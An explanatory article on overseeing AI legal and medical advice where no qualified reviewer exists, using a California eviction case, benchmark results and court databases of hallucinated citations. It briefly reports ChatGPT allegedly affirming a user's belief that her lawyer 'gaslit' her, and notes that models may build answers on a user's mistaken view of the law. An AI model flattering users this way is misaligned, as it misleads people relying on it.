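# Oversight of AI where no qualified human can review its work

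## What does it mean to have no qualified reviewer?

Human oversight of AI usually means *case-by-case review*, in which a *qualified reviewer* checks each output before anyone relies on it. A qualified reviewer has the knowledge to judge an output, the authority to stop or correct it, and responsibility for the result. For example, a radiologist looks at the scan that software has marked as suspicious, and a lawyer reads the brief that a language model drafted. Many rules on professional use of AI assume that this review takes place. But AI systems now also answer legal, medical and technical questions in places where no qualified reviewer reads the answers first. Somebody still has to work out whether those answers are right, who is responsible for the wrong ones, and how much checking the service needs at a minimum.

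Suppose a tenant in California has just received eviction papers. According to Legal Services of Northern California's *I was just served with court eviction papers*, she has 10 court days to file a response, called an answer. After that, the landlord can ask for a default judgment, which ends the case without her side of it. She describes her situation to a chatbot and gets back two fluent pages with a list of defenses, a statute or two and a filing deadline. She has to decide whether to file them without a lawyer to check them.

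The deadline alone is easy to get wrong. It is counted in court days, which exclude weekends and court holidays. When the count starts from a mailing date, California Courts' *Ask for a default judgment* adds 10 calendar days before the tenant counts as served. An undated *unlawful detainer defendant packet* from Trinity County Superior Court gives an older limit of five days, including weekends. A draft that relied on the old limit would lead the tenant to file early, which does no harm, but if she first asked on day seven, she would wrongly conclude that she was too late.

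Juan Carlos Cruz Mora, a tenant near Sacramento, faced the five-day limit when it was still in force. He tried to write the answer himself, but got scared and paid a lawyer $1,000. "With one word I could lose the case," he told CalMatters (2022).

An unqualified reviewer lacks, first of all, the knowledge to judge the work. A lawyer can see both what is wrong with a draft and what is missing from it, which is much harder. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, separates errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling decision that the draft never mentions. A reader can check for errors of commission by comparing the draft with the record. Nothing on the page points to errors of omission, so the only way to find them is to do the work again. Our tenant would struggle even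 with the easier kind. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes, based on court opinions, that people without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can make cases up.

The lawyer also has the authority to rewrite the draft or hold it back, and is responsible for it. A client can sue a careless lawyer and the bar can discipline one, which gives the lawyer a reason to be careful and the client recourse if something goes wrong.

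Without the lawyer, no one person performs all these functions. The tenant has full authority over her own case and bears the whole result, since it is her home, but she lacks the legal knowledge. The chatbot may have much of that knowledge, but it has no authority over the case and doesn't bear the result. Even together, they are not a qualified reviewer. The first legally trained person to read her draft may well be the landlord's lawyer. In the local figures collected in *Landlord and tenant eviction rep stats* (2023) by NCCRC, a coalition that campaigns for a right to counsel, an average of 83% of landlords and 4% of tenants have a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which funds civil legal aid in the United States, gives a much smaller national imbalance of four to one in landlords' favor, so the ratio depends heavily on which courts are counted.

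The draft may still be right. Tangermann's *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer* reports that Lynn White, another Californian, lost a jury trial over her eviction, then represented herself using ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity and got the eviction overturned. But someone in White's position has no good way to know beforehand whether her draft will win.

### Four ways to lack a reviewer

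The California tenant's obstacle is money. Lawyers in her county could check her draft in an hour, but she can't afford one or count on getting one for free. LSC reports that the legal aid organizations it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them.

Suppose she has a cousin who practices law in Mexico City. He reads the chatbot's explanation in Spanish and can tell that parts of it are muddled. But he is qualified in another jurisdiction, and he does not know California's eviction defenses and cannot appear for her in a California court. Language can also prevent a local expert from reviewing a chatbot's answer. A tenant lawyer who reads only English cannot check what a chatbot told her client in Vietnamese.

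In other cases the right expert is present but cannot keep up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) considers AI companies that hand their own research over to AI. Automated researchers could produce more code, experiments and decisions per day than the human staff can review, and some results might rest on mathematics that the staff cannot follow. Very long computer-checked proofs pose the same problem for mathematicians.

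Finally, a rule or an employer can name a reviewer who is unable to judge the work. New York's courts adopted an AI policy, effective June 2026, with a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge adopts it, anyone filing a document must "carefully review" any AI-assisted text and ensure it contains no fabricated cases. Their signature certifies the review, and the court may impose sanctions if the review was inadequate. The rule also covers *self-represented* (or pro se) *litigants*, who conduct their own cases without a lawyer. Williams objects that the duty falls on the people least able to carry it out. Lawyers are in a difficult position too. A committee of the state bar association questioned whether "supervision-without-understanding" of AI could work at all, but still told lawyers to vet their tools for reliability.

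These situations should be kept separate because they need different remedies, and because a nominal reviewer hides the problem from anyone counting how much work gets reviewed. Money would solve the tenant's problem. LSC estimates that lawyers for all low-income tenants facing eviction in the United States would cost between $3.3 billion and $4.1 billion, but spending on lawyers would not help a mathematician with a proof too long to read. One person can also be in two of these situations at once. If the tenant were in New York, before a judge who has adopted the model rule, she would be the official reviewer of a draft she cannot judge, because she could not afford a lawyer who can. Her filing would still officially count as reviewed by a human.

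### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define terms that let us compare these cases on one scale. They write about AI research inside companies, but their definitions also apply fairly well to law and medicine. An actor has oversight to the extent that it understands a process and exercises informed control over it. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight that a use of AI needs (oversight demand) and the oversight it gets. They separately define oversight capacity as the ability to oversee, which includes expertise, staff time, and monitoring tools.

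Add and subtract capacity, and the gap splits into two parts:

gap = demand − achieved = (demand − capacity) + (capacity − achieved)

AI work may go unchecked because there is a shortage of people or tools able to check it, or because somebody could have checked it and did not. Chan and colleagues name financial cost and negligence as reasons why an organization might leave this capacity unused. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, which Williams cites, a court sanctioned lawyers for citing fictitious cases in filings they were qualified to check.

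Health care has both a shortage of qualified people and qualified people without jobs. *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (World Health Organization, 2026) reports that the WHO African region has 46% of the health workers it needs. In 2024, about 943,000 trained health workers there were unemployed. A patient who asks a chatbot because the clinic has no nurse may live in the same town as a nurse whom nobody has the budget to hire. Unemployment is the smaller part of the problem, though, since the unemployed workers equal about a sixth of the 5.85 million shortage that WHO projects for the region by 2030.

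Demand for oversight also changes, rising when a system makes more mistakes, produces more output or takes on higher-stakes decisions, and falling as systems become more accurate. Design can lower it too. For example, a reviewer has less to check when a tenant ticks boxes on a court's standard form than when the tenant files two pages of free prose. How much oversight is enough is partly a value judgment, because checking takes time and money, so Chan and colleagues track changes in demand rather than try to set its absolute level. The gap is therefore more useful for finding where a problem is than for measuring how large it is.

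### Why customers do not catch the errors

Competition can replace some review when buyers can judge quality for themselves. People stop going to a bad restaurant after one meal, and the restaurant improves or closes. But legal advice is what economists call a *credence good*, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it and has to take it on trust.

If the tenant files the chatbot's answer and loses, the draft may have left out a winning defense, or she may have had no defense to raise. If she wins, the landlord's notice may have been so defective that any answer would have worked. She can't tell how much the draft mattered, because she sees only one outcome and may never be in another eviction case. If she rates the product, she will rate what she could observe, such as its speed, price and tone. A provider that learns from such ratings will make its product faster,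 cheaper and more reassuring, but not necessarily better at drafting answers.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an extreme case from a pending lawsuit in Illinois. The insurer Nippon Life alleges that, a year after Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed barred her from reopening it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it replied that he had. She then fired her lawyers and, the insurer alleges, made more than 60 filings that ChatGPT wrote. No court has found these facts, but if they are roughly right, she had both qualified and unqualified advice and chose the advice that agreed with her.

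Some larger-scale evidence suggests that what a layperson can see in a legal document is a poor guide to how it will fare. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared self-represented plaintiffs' complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) in US federal courts by whether their style resembled AI writing. The AI-like complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 for the rest. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-like complaints and 53.6% of the others. This does not prove that the AI drafted badly, because easier drafting may bring weaker cases to court and many of the recent cases are still open. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found little change in how self-represented federal cases as a whole end: dismissals rose from about 60% of resolved cases to 63%, while outright losses fell from 19% to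 13%. Still, these numbers give little support to a tenant who takes a page full of citations as a sign of quality.

Human lawyers also sell a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge. Societies have mostly compensated for this by licensing lawyers, disciplining them and letting clients sue them, and all of these safeguards work through a responsible person. When an AI service has no reviewer, market feedback is still weak and many of these safeguards are lost.

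The provider does find out about some errors. A judge or opposing lawyer who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, and may say so in public. A missed defense produces no such signal, and neither does a wrong answer that persuades someone not to go to court.

### How many people are in this position

The usual figure for unmet legal need in the United States comes from LSC's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022), which draws on a survey of about 5,000 adults. Low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems, including problems for which nobody looked for a lawyer. Cost is part of the reason, since 53% of low-income Americans doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford. In state courts, which hear most civil cases, an estimated three in four cases have at least one side without a lawyer, according to *The Surge of Pro Se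 Plaintiffs* (2026).

WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* projects a worldwide shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, up from the 10 million projected in 2022. Even where a health worker is available, they may not be able to check an AI's work reliably. WHO found that health workers in Africa correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and give appropriate treatment in only 40% of those.

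The number of people who already use AI in place of a lawyer is much less certain. Kalish writes that two recent studies found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of self-represented filings, but the studies measured something slightly different.

The 18% figure comes from Shah and Levy, who ran a commercial AI-text detector, Pangram, on 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. That figure covers complaints by both lawyers and self-represented people, and the archive they used underrepresents the self-represented. With only 200 documents, its 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 24%.

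Cohen-Sasson looked only at self-represented plaintiffs, in two large categories of federal case, and got a lower number. The study's measure combines three traits of AI prose: even sentence lengths, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some human writing scores high on all three, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of complaints that crossed the threshold before ChatGPT existed. That left 13.9% of freely written complaints after ChatGPT's release, and 4.3% of those on standard court forms. The 13.9% rises to 15.4% with a looser threshold and falls to 10.3% with a stricter one. The flagged plaintiffs were not clearly poorer than the others. Courts had waived the filing fee for 27.3% of them and 24.4% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. This is a reason to doubt that everyone who drafts with AI does so because a lawyer costs too much.

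Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* raises several doubts about Shah and Levy's AI detector, Pangram. The benchmark behind Pangram did not include legal text. Other detectors have wrongly flagged non-native English writers. Paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6% in one experiment, and documents that mix human and machine writing also lower accuracy. Shah and Levy can answer the first doubt fairly well, because their detector flagged only one of the 800 legal complaints from before ChatGPT. That result is weaker evidence about non-native writers who represent themselves, since the sample contains few self-represented people. It also doesn't show how much AI text the detector misses, and any missed text would make the true share of complaints with AI text higher than the flagged share.

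Both studies also found that self-represented plaintiffs file a growing share of federal civil cases, up from a long-run 11% to about 17%. Whether AI caused the increase is disputed. Neither study claims to have shown that it did, and the Georgetown response points to household debt and to federal agencies bringing fewer such cases themselves.

A more basic limit for oversight is that a detector analyzes only the text, so it cannot show who read a filing before it was submitted. A legal aid lawyer may have checked every line of a complaint that the detector flags. The detector can also miss a chatbot's influence when a plaintiff writes up its advice in her own words. If that advice was to leave out her best argument, the detector will not reveal the omission.

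## How often is AI legal output wrong?

A missing reviewer matters more when AI makes more errors. Published error rates range from a few percent to 88%. Better models explain part of that spread, but researchers have also counted very different things as errors.

### Which errors could a layperson notice?

Suppose the California tenant checks her two-page draft for mistakes. The kind she is most likely to have heard of is *invented authority*, such as a case that does not exist. This is the best-known form of *hallucination*, AI output that states something false as fact. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool that shows whether a citation leads to a real case, so she has a decent chance of catching an invented one if she knows to check.

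A draft can also cite a real case for something the court never said. To catch that, she would have to find, read and understand the opinion. Such an error can remain even after a correction, as it did in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a new version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

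*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source, even if described accurately, supports a legal claim only if it applies to the right jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. For example, a word-for-word quote from a Nevada ruling on commercial leases could still fail to support a California tenant's claim.

Outdated law is harder to spot because it was once correct. Lawyers check for it with a citator, a service that tracks whether later decisions have overturned a case, but the established citators require a paid subscription. The tenant has a better chance of catching a wrong procedure or deadline. She can check the draft's filing date against the court's self-help page, if the page is current and she looks before the deadline passes.

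Finally, the draft may state the law correctly but apply it to the wrong facts. For example, it may raise a defense available only to tenants who told the landlord about a defect, when she never did. She knows her own history better than any lawyer, but she doesn't know which parts matter. The mistake may also start with her. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may accept a user's mistaken idea of the law and build its answer on it. The answer will then look right to her because it agrees with what she already believed.

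An AI draft can also go wrong in what it omits or concedes. Hicks summarizes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Hicks relies on a lawyer who knows the client and the case to catch this kind of mistake.

### The older error rates

Many discussions of legal AI still quote two studies of systems that are now several generations old. In one of them, *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked general chatbots about US federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* reports hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2 in that study.

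*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) tested commercial research tools that retrieve legal documents and then write an answer from them. The tools were Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI (Pfefferkorn, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*). They hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*), although vendors had marketed some such tools as hallucination-free. The failures included misgrounded answers, in which the cited source does not support the claim.

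*Who Checks the Citations?*, which Demir cites, compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and found that their rates of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 produced more hallucinated citations than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

### What has improved since

Newer tests mostly measure whether a whole piece of work is right. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions on US law. Each question has a checklist of everything a correct answer must contain, with 9.4 items on average. An AI agent can search the web and a case-law database for up to three hours. Its answer passes only if it satisfies every item and its citations hold up.

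Claude Opus 4.8 did best of 13 models released between February and June 2026, passing on 42.9% of the questions. It scored 85.4% with partial credit for incomplete answers. Across all models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted checklist items, which include the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% satisfied the whole checklist and failed only because a citation was invalid or led to the wrong source.

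An AI model, GPT-5.4, did the grading. On a sample of 341 checklist items, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, while the attorneys agreed with one another 83.4% of the time. The AI seems about as reliable as a human grader, but some of the failures probably reflect points on which lawyers would disagree.

Scores have risen since then. On the live leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.8% on November 5, compared with 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. But newer models do not always score higher. GPT-6 Sol passed 28.9% of the questions, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 48.1%. Scores also vary widely by area of law. The average model passed 48.8% of the health law questions but only 15.9% of the family law questions. Housing is not among the eight areas tested.

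Good answers don't have to be expensive. Gemini 4 Carbon took 52 minutes and cost $8.74 per question, while Muse Spark 1.3 Max scored within half a point of it in about five minutes for $0.59. Access to search matters much more than price. When Drozdov and colleagues removed the search tools and allowed only a single response, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. A tenant whose chatbot answers without searching is therefore getting much worse answers than the headline score suggests.

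Some models now rarely fabricate information. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tests AI agents on 120 law-firm tasks, such as reviewing a stack of contracts before an acquisition. Three AI judges grade the results against a checklist, and a separate check compares each document with what the agent was given. Astra for Law 6.2, released in November 2026, averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, meaning ones that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. That is about one in every 33 tasks. It also had the highest share of fully correct work, at 20.8%.

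The same test shows how much the choice of model matters. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, more than 50 times as many as Astra for Law, even though it met slightly more of the checklist items (96.0% compared with 94.4%). It also scores close to the top on Legal Research Bench, where GPT-6 Astra scores a middling 39.4% despite averaging only 0.03 hallucinations per task. Someone who picks a model by its overall score could easily end up with one that covers more of the required points but also hallucinates more.

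Small, cheap models, at least, still misdescribe cases. Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion that cites another case, and asked which of several listed holdings (the rules a decision stands for) the court had cited the case for. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from a different case, which made "none of these" the correct answer. Six general language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. A chatbot is in roughly the same position when it has to support an argument and the case it needs does not exist. Demir ran the models with little or no reasoning, so they might do better with more.

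These figures are hard to compare with the old 17% to 33%. Magesh and colleagues counted hallucinations per query, Artificial Analysis counts them per task, and Drozdov and colleagues fail an answer that omits a required point even if every sentence in it is true. The evidence does support the weaker claim that the best current systems make things up much less often but still leave out a great deal. This is a mixed improvement for users without a lawyer, because made-up material is the kind of error they could have caught by looking it up.

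### How lawyers do on the same questions

Legal Research Bench has no human baseline, so its 55.8% pass rate doesn't show how AI compares with practicing lawyers, who might also miss items on a nine-point checklist. The best direct comparison is an older study, Vals AI's *VLAIR*. Lawyers at a US firm answered 200 legal research questions using any tools except generative AI, and four AI products answered the same questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and form 10%.

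The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored between 78% and 81%. Alexi, which makes one of the products, reports that the lawyers scored 71% on accuracy. General-purpose ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialized legal products, but its sources were weaker.

There are reasons to discount this result a little. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores therefore cover only products whose makers chose to release them. The lawyers also wrote shorter answers, which lost points for missing elements. But the lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products, and someone who will act on a single answer may care more about the chance of a worthless one than about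 the average score.

The results of other comparisons with people also depend on the task. In a blinded study by Salinas and colleagues, summarized in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 16 US law professors preferred models' short answers to those of their peers. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) found that models passed Indian legal exams but that none beat the top human candidate on long written answers.

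AI answers can be better than an ordinary lawyer's and still be incomplete about half the time. But the questions in *VLAIR* and Legal Research Bench came from lawyers, who had already picked out the relevant facts. A tenant has to do that herself, and she has no lawyer to compare the answer with. None of these tests measured how well she would have done without AI.

### How small errors add up

The tenant's draft contains many legal statements, and one wrong one may be enough to hurt her. Suppose that it makes 20 statements about the law and that each has the same probability *p* of being wrong. If the errors are also independent, meaning that a mistake in one statement makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, then all 20 are correct with probability (1 − *p*)^20. The probability of at least one error is:

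1 − (1 − *p*)^20

| Chance that each statement is wrong | Chance of at least one error in 20 statements |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |

If a system gets 5% of statements wrong and its errors are independent, nearly two-thirds of its 20-statement drafts will contain at least one error. For 95% of those drafts to be entirely correct, its error rate would have to fall to about one in 390 statements.

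This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, which is probably false. If a model mistakenly relies on the rules for commercial leases, or on a statute that has since changed, several statements in the draft will be wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the 20 statements are always all right or all wrong, a 5% error rate per statement gives only a 5% chance of a flawed draft. The average is still one error per draft, but all the errors are in 5% of the drafts.

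Legal Research Bench provides a rough check on the table's figures. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available credit on checklists that averaged 9.4 items. If it had an independent 85.4% chance of satisfying each item, it would pass about 0.854^9.4, or 23%, of the questions. It actually passed 42.9%. Checklists of uneven length explain part of the difference, and clustered errors probably explain much of the rest. The table therefore probably overstates how many drafts contain an error. Clustering would also give the tenant good reason to distrust the rest of her draft if she finds one error in it.

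Many errors are also harmless. The formula gives a misnumbered subsection, which may not hurt her case, the same weight as a wrong deadline, which can lose it.

### What court records show

Court decisions provide evidence of AI errors in real filings. The largest collection is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in 2025. It covers decisions from dozens of countries in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

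Most of them involve self-represented litigants, though Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. Besides invented cases, the errors include real authorities cited for propositions they do not support, which Demir found in 933 of the 2,203 matters recorded as of October 19. One filing can contain several kinds of error. In a Kansas appeal that Charlotin lists, a self-represented party cited three invented cases, misrepresented two real ones and relied on one that a court had overturned.

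The number of new cases has fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and considers the total fairly small. This fits the benchmark results on invention. But any cases that reach the database late would make the recent counts too low. The errors may also be changing form. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law, which are harder for a court to notice than a case that doesn't exist.

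Self-represented people are also the majority in national counts. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found 111 Canadian decisions published between January 2024 and March 10, 2026 that flagged fictitious citations, with at least 211 such citations in total. Self-represented litigants had filed them in 87 of the 111 decisions. Seven of the 111 were published in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. In 82 of the 111, the court found or presumed that AI was the source.

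In the UK, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee grew from 76 entries in early September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 by October 28 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Lee provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. The tracker includes suspected and disputed incidents as well as confirmed ones, so it is not directly comparable with the Canadian count.

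### Why these counts are not error rates

An error rate needs a denominator, in this case the number of filings that people prepared with AI, and nobody knows that number. The number of decisions in a database is roughly the product of four quantities:

decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with an error × share detected × share that a court writes about

Very different error rates can produce the same number of court decisions about AI errors. If 20% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings contain an error, and courts detect and write about half of those, the result is 1,000 decisions. A million filings with a 1% error rate also produce 1,000 if courts detect and write about a tenth of the filings with errors. These numbers are made up, but they show that the count can rise even as AI improves, if use grows faster than accuracy. A falling count could mean that AI makes fewer mistakes, or that its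 mistakes are harder for judges to notice.

The breakdowns have the same weakness. Self-represented people may account for most cases because they check less, use AI more, or are so numerous, or because lawyers catch more of their own errors before filing. Lee warns that the UK percentages do not establish how error rates compare between groups. Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool. Without knowing how many small firms use AI and how many of them use ChatGPT, we cannot conclude from these figures that small firms are unusually careless or that ChatGPT is unusually unreliable.

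Even the number of known cases varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while the commercial services Lexis and Westlaw had put warning notices on 889 and 797, respectively. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which compared the three, points out that they include only cases in which someone was caught and the court reported it.

In 54 of the 111 Canadian decisions, the court said that a party had cited fictitious cases but did not identify them. Each of those decisions may involve several, so Macintosh Zheng treats 211 as the minimum number of fictitious cases. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker and so has some interest in the problem being large, but the reasoning holds regardless.

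Courts miss other errors. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal case in Kansas from January 2026, the judge warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through a commercial checker he had developed and found at least two hallucinations, along with several misrepresentations of real sources.

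## Are errors more common where reviewers are scarce?

Language models learn from text, so they may make more mistakes about the law of places that few people write about. Such places may also have few lawyers to catch the mistakes. If both are true, the effects multiply. Suppose AI gets 10% of answers wrong in one country and 20% in another, and experts catch half the errors in the first country and none in the second. Then uncaught errors make up 5% of answers in the first country and 20% in the second, which is four times as many, although the AI's error rate is only twice as high.

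There is decent evidence that error rates differ from place to place, but a shortage of text explains only part of the difference. It is much less certain that errors are more common where experts are scarce, because none of the tests below measured how many experts a place has.

### The same problems in three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared how accurate AI is on the law of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They used functionalism, a method from comparative law that compares how legal systems solve the same practical problem. They took 100 problems about housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic from a Reddit legal advice forum and rewrote each so that it could have happened in any of the three cities. In one, a tenant has waited 45 days for the return of a security deposit and asks how long the landlord can keep it.

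Curran and colleagues asked three models from late 2024 to answer each question, cite a specific provision and summarize it. The researchers ran every question ten times and kept the most frequent response. Two lawyers then looked up the provisions. They counted a summary as a minor hallucination if it got most of the essentials right, for example when the citation was one subsection off, and as a major one if it was worse.

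| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% (13%) | 58% (40%) | 55% (38%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% (25%) | 57% (36%) | 65% (46%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% (34%) | 49% (36%) | 63% (54%) |
| All three | 45% (24%) | 55% (37%) | 61% (46%) |

*Share of responses with any hallucination, with major hallucinations alone in brackets.*

Only 0.5% of responses cited a law that did not exist, so looking up the law's name would have caught almost none of these errors.

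A chi-square test estimates whether chance could explain the differences between cities. The models hallucinated in 483 of 900 responses, so if the city made no difference, we would expect 161 in each. The actual numbers were 136, 164 and 183. The test compares these counts, and the matching counts of responses without a hallucination, with the expected ones:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 14.99

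Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 1,000 tries. For major hallucinations the value is 32.07, which is even less likely. But the test assumes that the 900 responses are independent. All three models answered the same 100 questions and probably failed together on some of them, so the result looks more certain than it is. Each model alone still shows a significant difference in major hallucinations. For hallucinations of any kind, only Claude's difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

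Curran and colleagues suggest that models are trained on more text about California, with its 39 million people, than about New South Wales, with 8 million, though they did not try to establish a cause. One comparison within Sydney fits this explanation. When the models cited the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, they hallucinated 39% of the time. They got the New South Wales Residential Tenancies Act wrong all 32 times they cited it.

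That comparison has another explanation, since the models did worst on housing in all three cities. How a place organizes its law may matter too. Responses about Los Angeles cited just 37 different laws, because California puts much of its law into a few large codes, while responses about London cited 78. All three cities have plenty of lawyers, so the study cannot show what happens where lawyers are scarce. The models are also two years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

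Curran and colleagues also grouped the responses by how many of the ten runs had produced exactly the same wording, and compared hallucination rates between the groups. The more often a model repeated a response, the less often it hallucinated. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.89 for all hallucinations and −0.94 for major ones, though it was weaker for GPT-4o, at about −0.6. Varying answers are therefore a possible warning sign for someone without an expert, but a model can also repeat the same mistake in all ten runs.

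### Laws with less text behind them

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) separated the effect of the law a question covered from the effect of the language it was asked in. Three freely available models were given 60 questions on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 60 on its Saudi counterpart, each in both Arabic and English. The models could not search the web.

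The three models correctly identified the article governing a given matter 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. The language of the question made little difference. One model did somewhat better in Arabic and the other two in English, but chance could explain these gaps.

The wrong answers were also hard to spot. On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. The models gave a confidence of at least 80% for 91% of the citations they fabricated. Usage limits stopped the test after 372 of 720 planned responses, but the gap between the two laws is too large for that to matter much. The choice of laws is a bigger limitation. Few statutes have as much written about them as the GDPR, and the Saudi law is both newer and less discussed, so we cannot tell from this test which of these causes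 the errors.

Search can make up for some of the missing text. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on Thai court cases and graded their answers with the Thai bar exam's rubric. Without search, only five of the models with downloadable weights could recall any Thai law. With search, 27 of the 33 models improved and six got worse, and the best scored 7.78 out of 10. But a chatbot that uses search may also find a decision that cites an outdated version of a law. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked cite law that has since changed.

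A low score in one country does not show that AI is worse there than elsewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. Only about half the legal provisions the models cited were correct. These models had no access to search. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored low on US law without search, passing only 8.7% of the questions in Legal Research Bench. The two tests use different questions and grading, so they don't clearly show that AI is worse at either country's law.

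The Colombian test also shows why a second chatbot is a poor substitute for a missing expert. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best model on its own.

Some results go against the hypothesis. Greek has far fewer speakers than English, yet the best models in *GreekBarBench* (2025) outscored the average legal expert on Greek bar exams, though not the top 5%. Japan has no shortage of legal text or lawyers, but *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that a group of older models hallucinated 66.9% of the court precedents they cited, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. Error rates may depend as much on the kind of source a question requires as on the country.

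Most countries have no test of AI on their law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues list 53 legal benchmarks covering 19 jurisdictions, none of them in Africa or Latin America, though the Colombian researchers know of six from Brazil. Writing and grading legal questions requires lawyers, so the places with the fewest experts are the least likely to have a published error rate.

AI graders could save some of that work, but somebody has to check them first. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looked at 650 papers that mention AI graders. Only 33 dealt with multilingual settings or languages with little digital text, and those tended to rely too heavily on the grader.

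### When the question is in another language

Alrajeh's questions all named the law they were about, but ordinary users often don't. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that a chatbot's guess about the user's country depends partly on the language of the question. A California tenant who asks about eviction in Spanish without saying where she lives could get a fluent answer about another country's rules.

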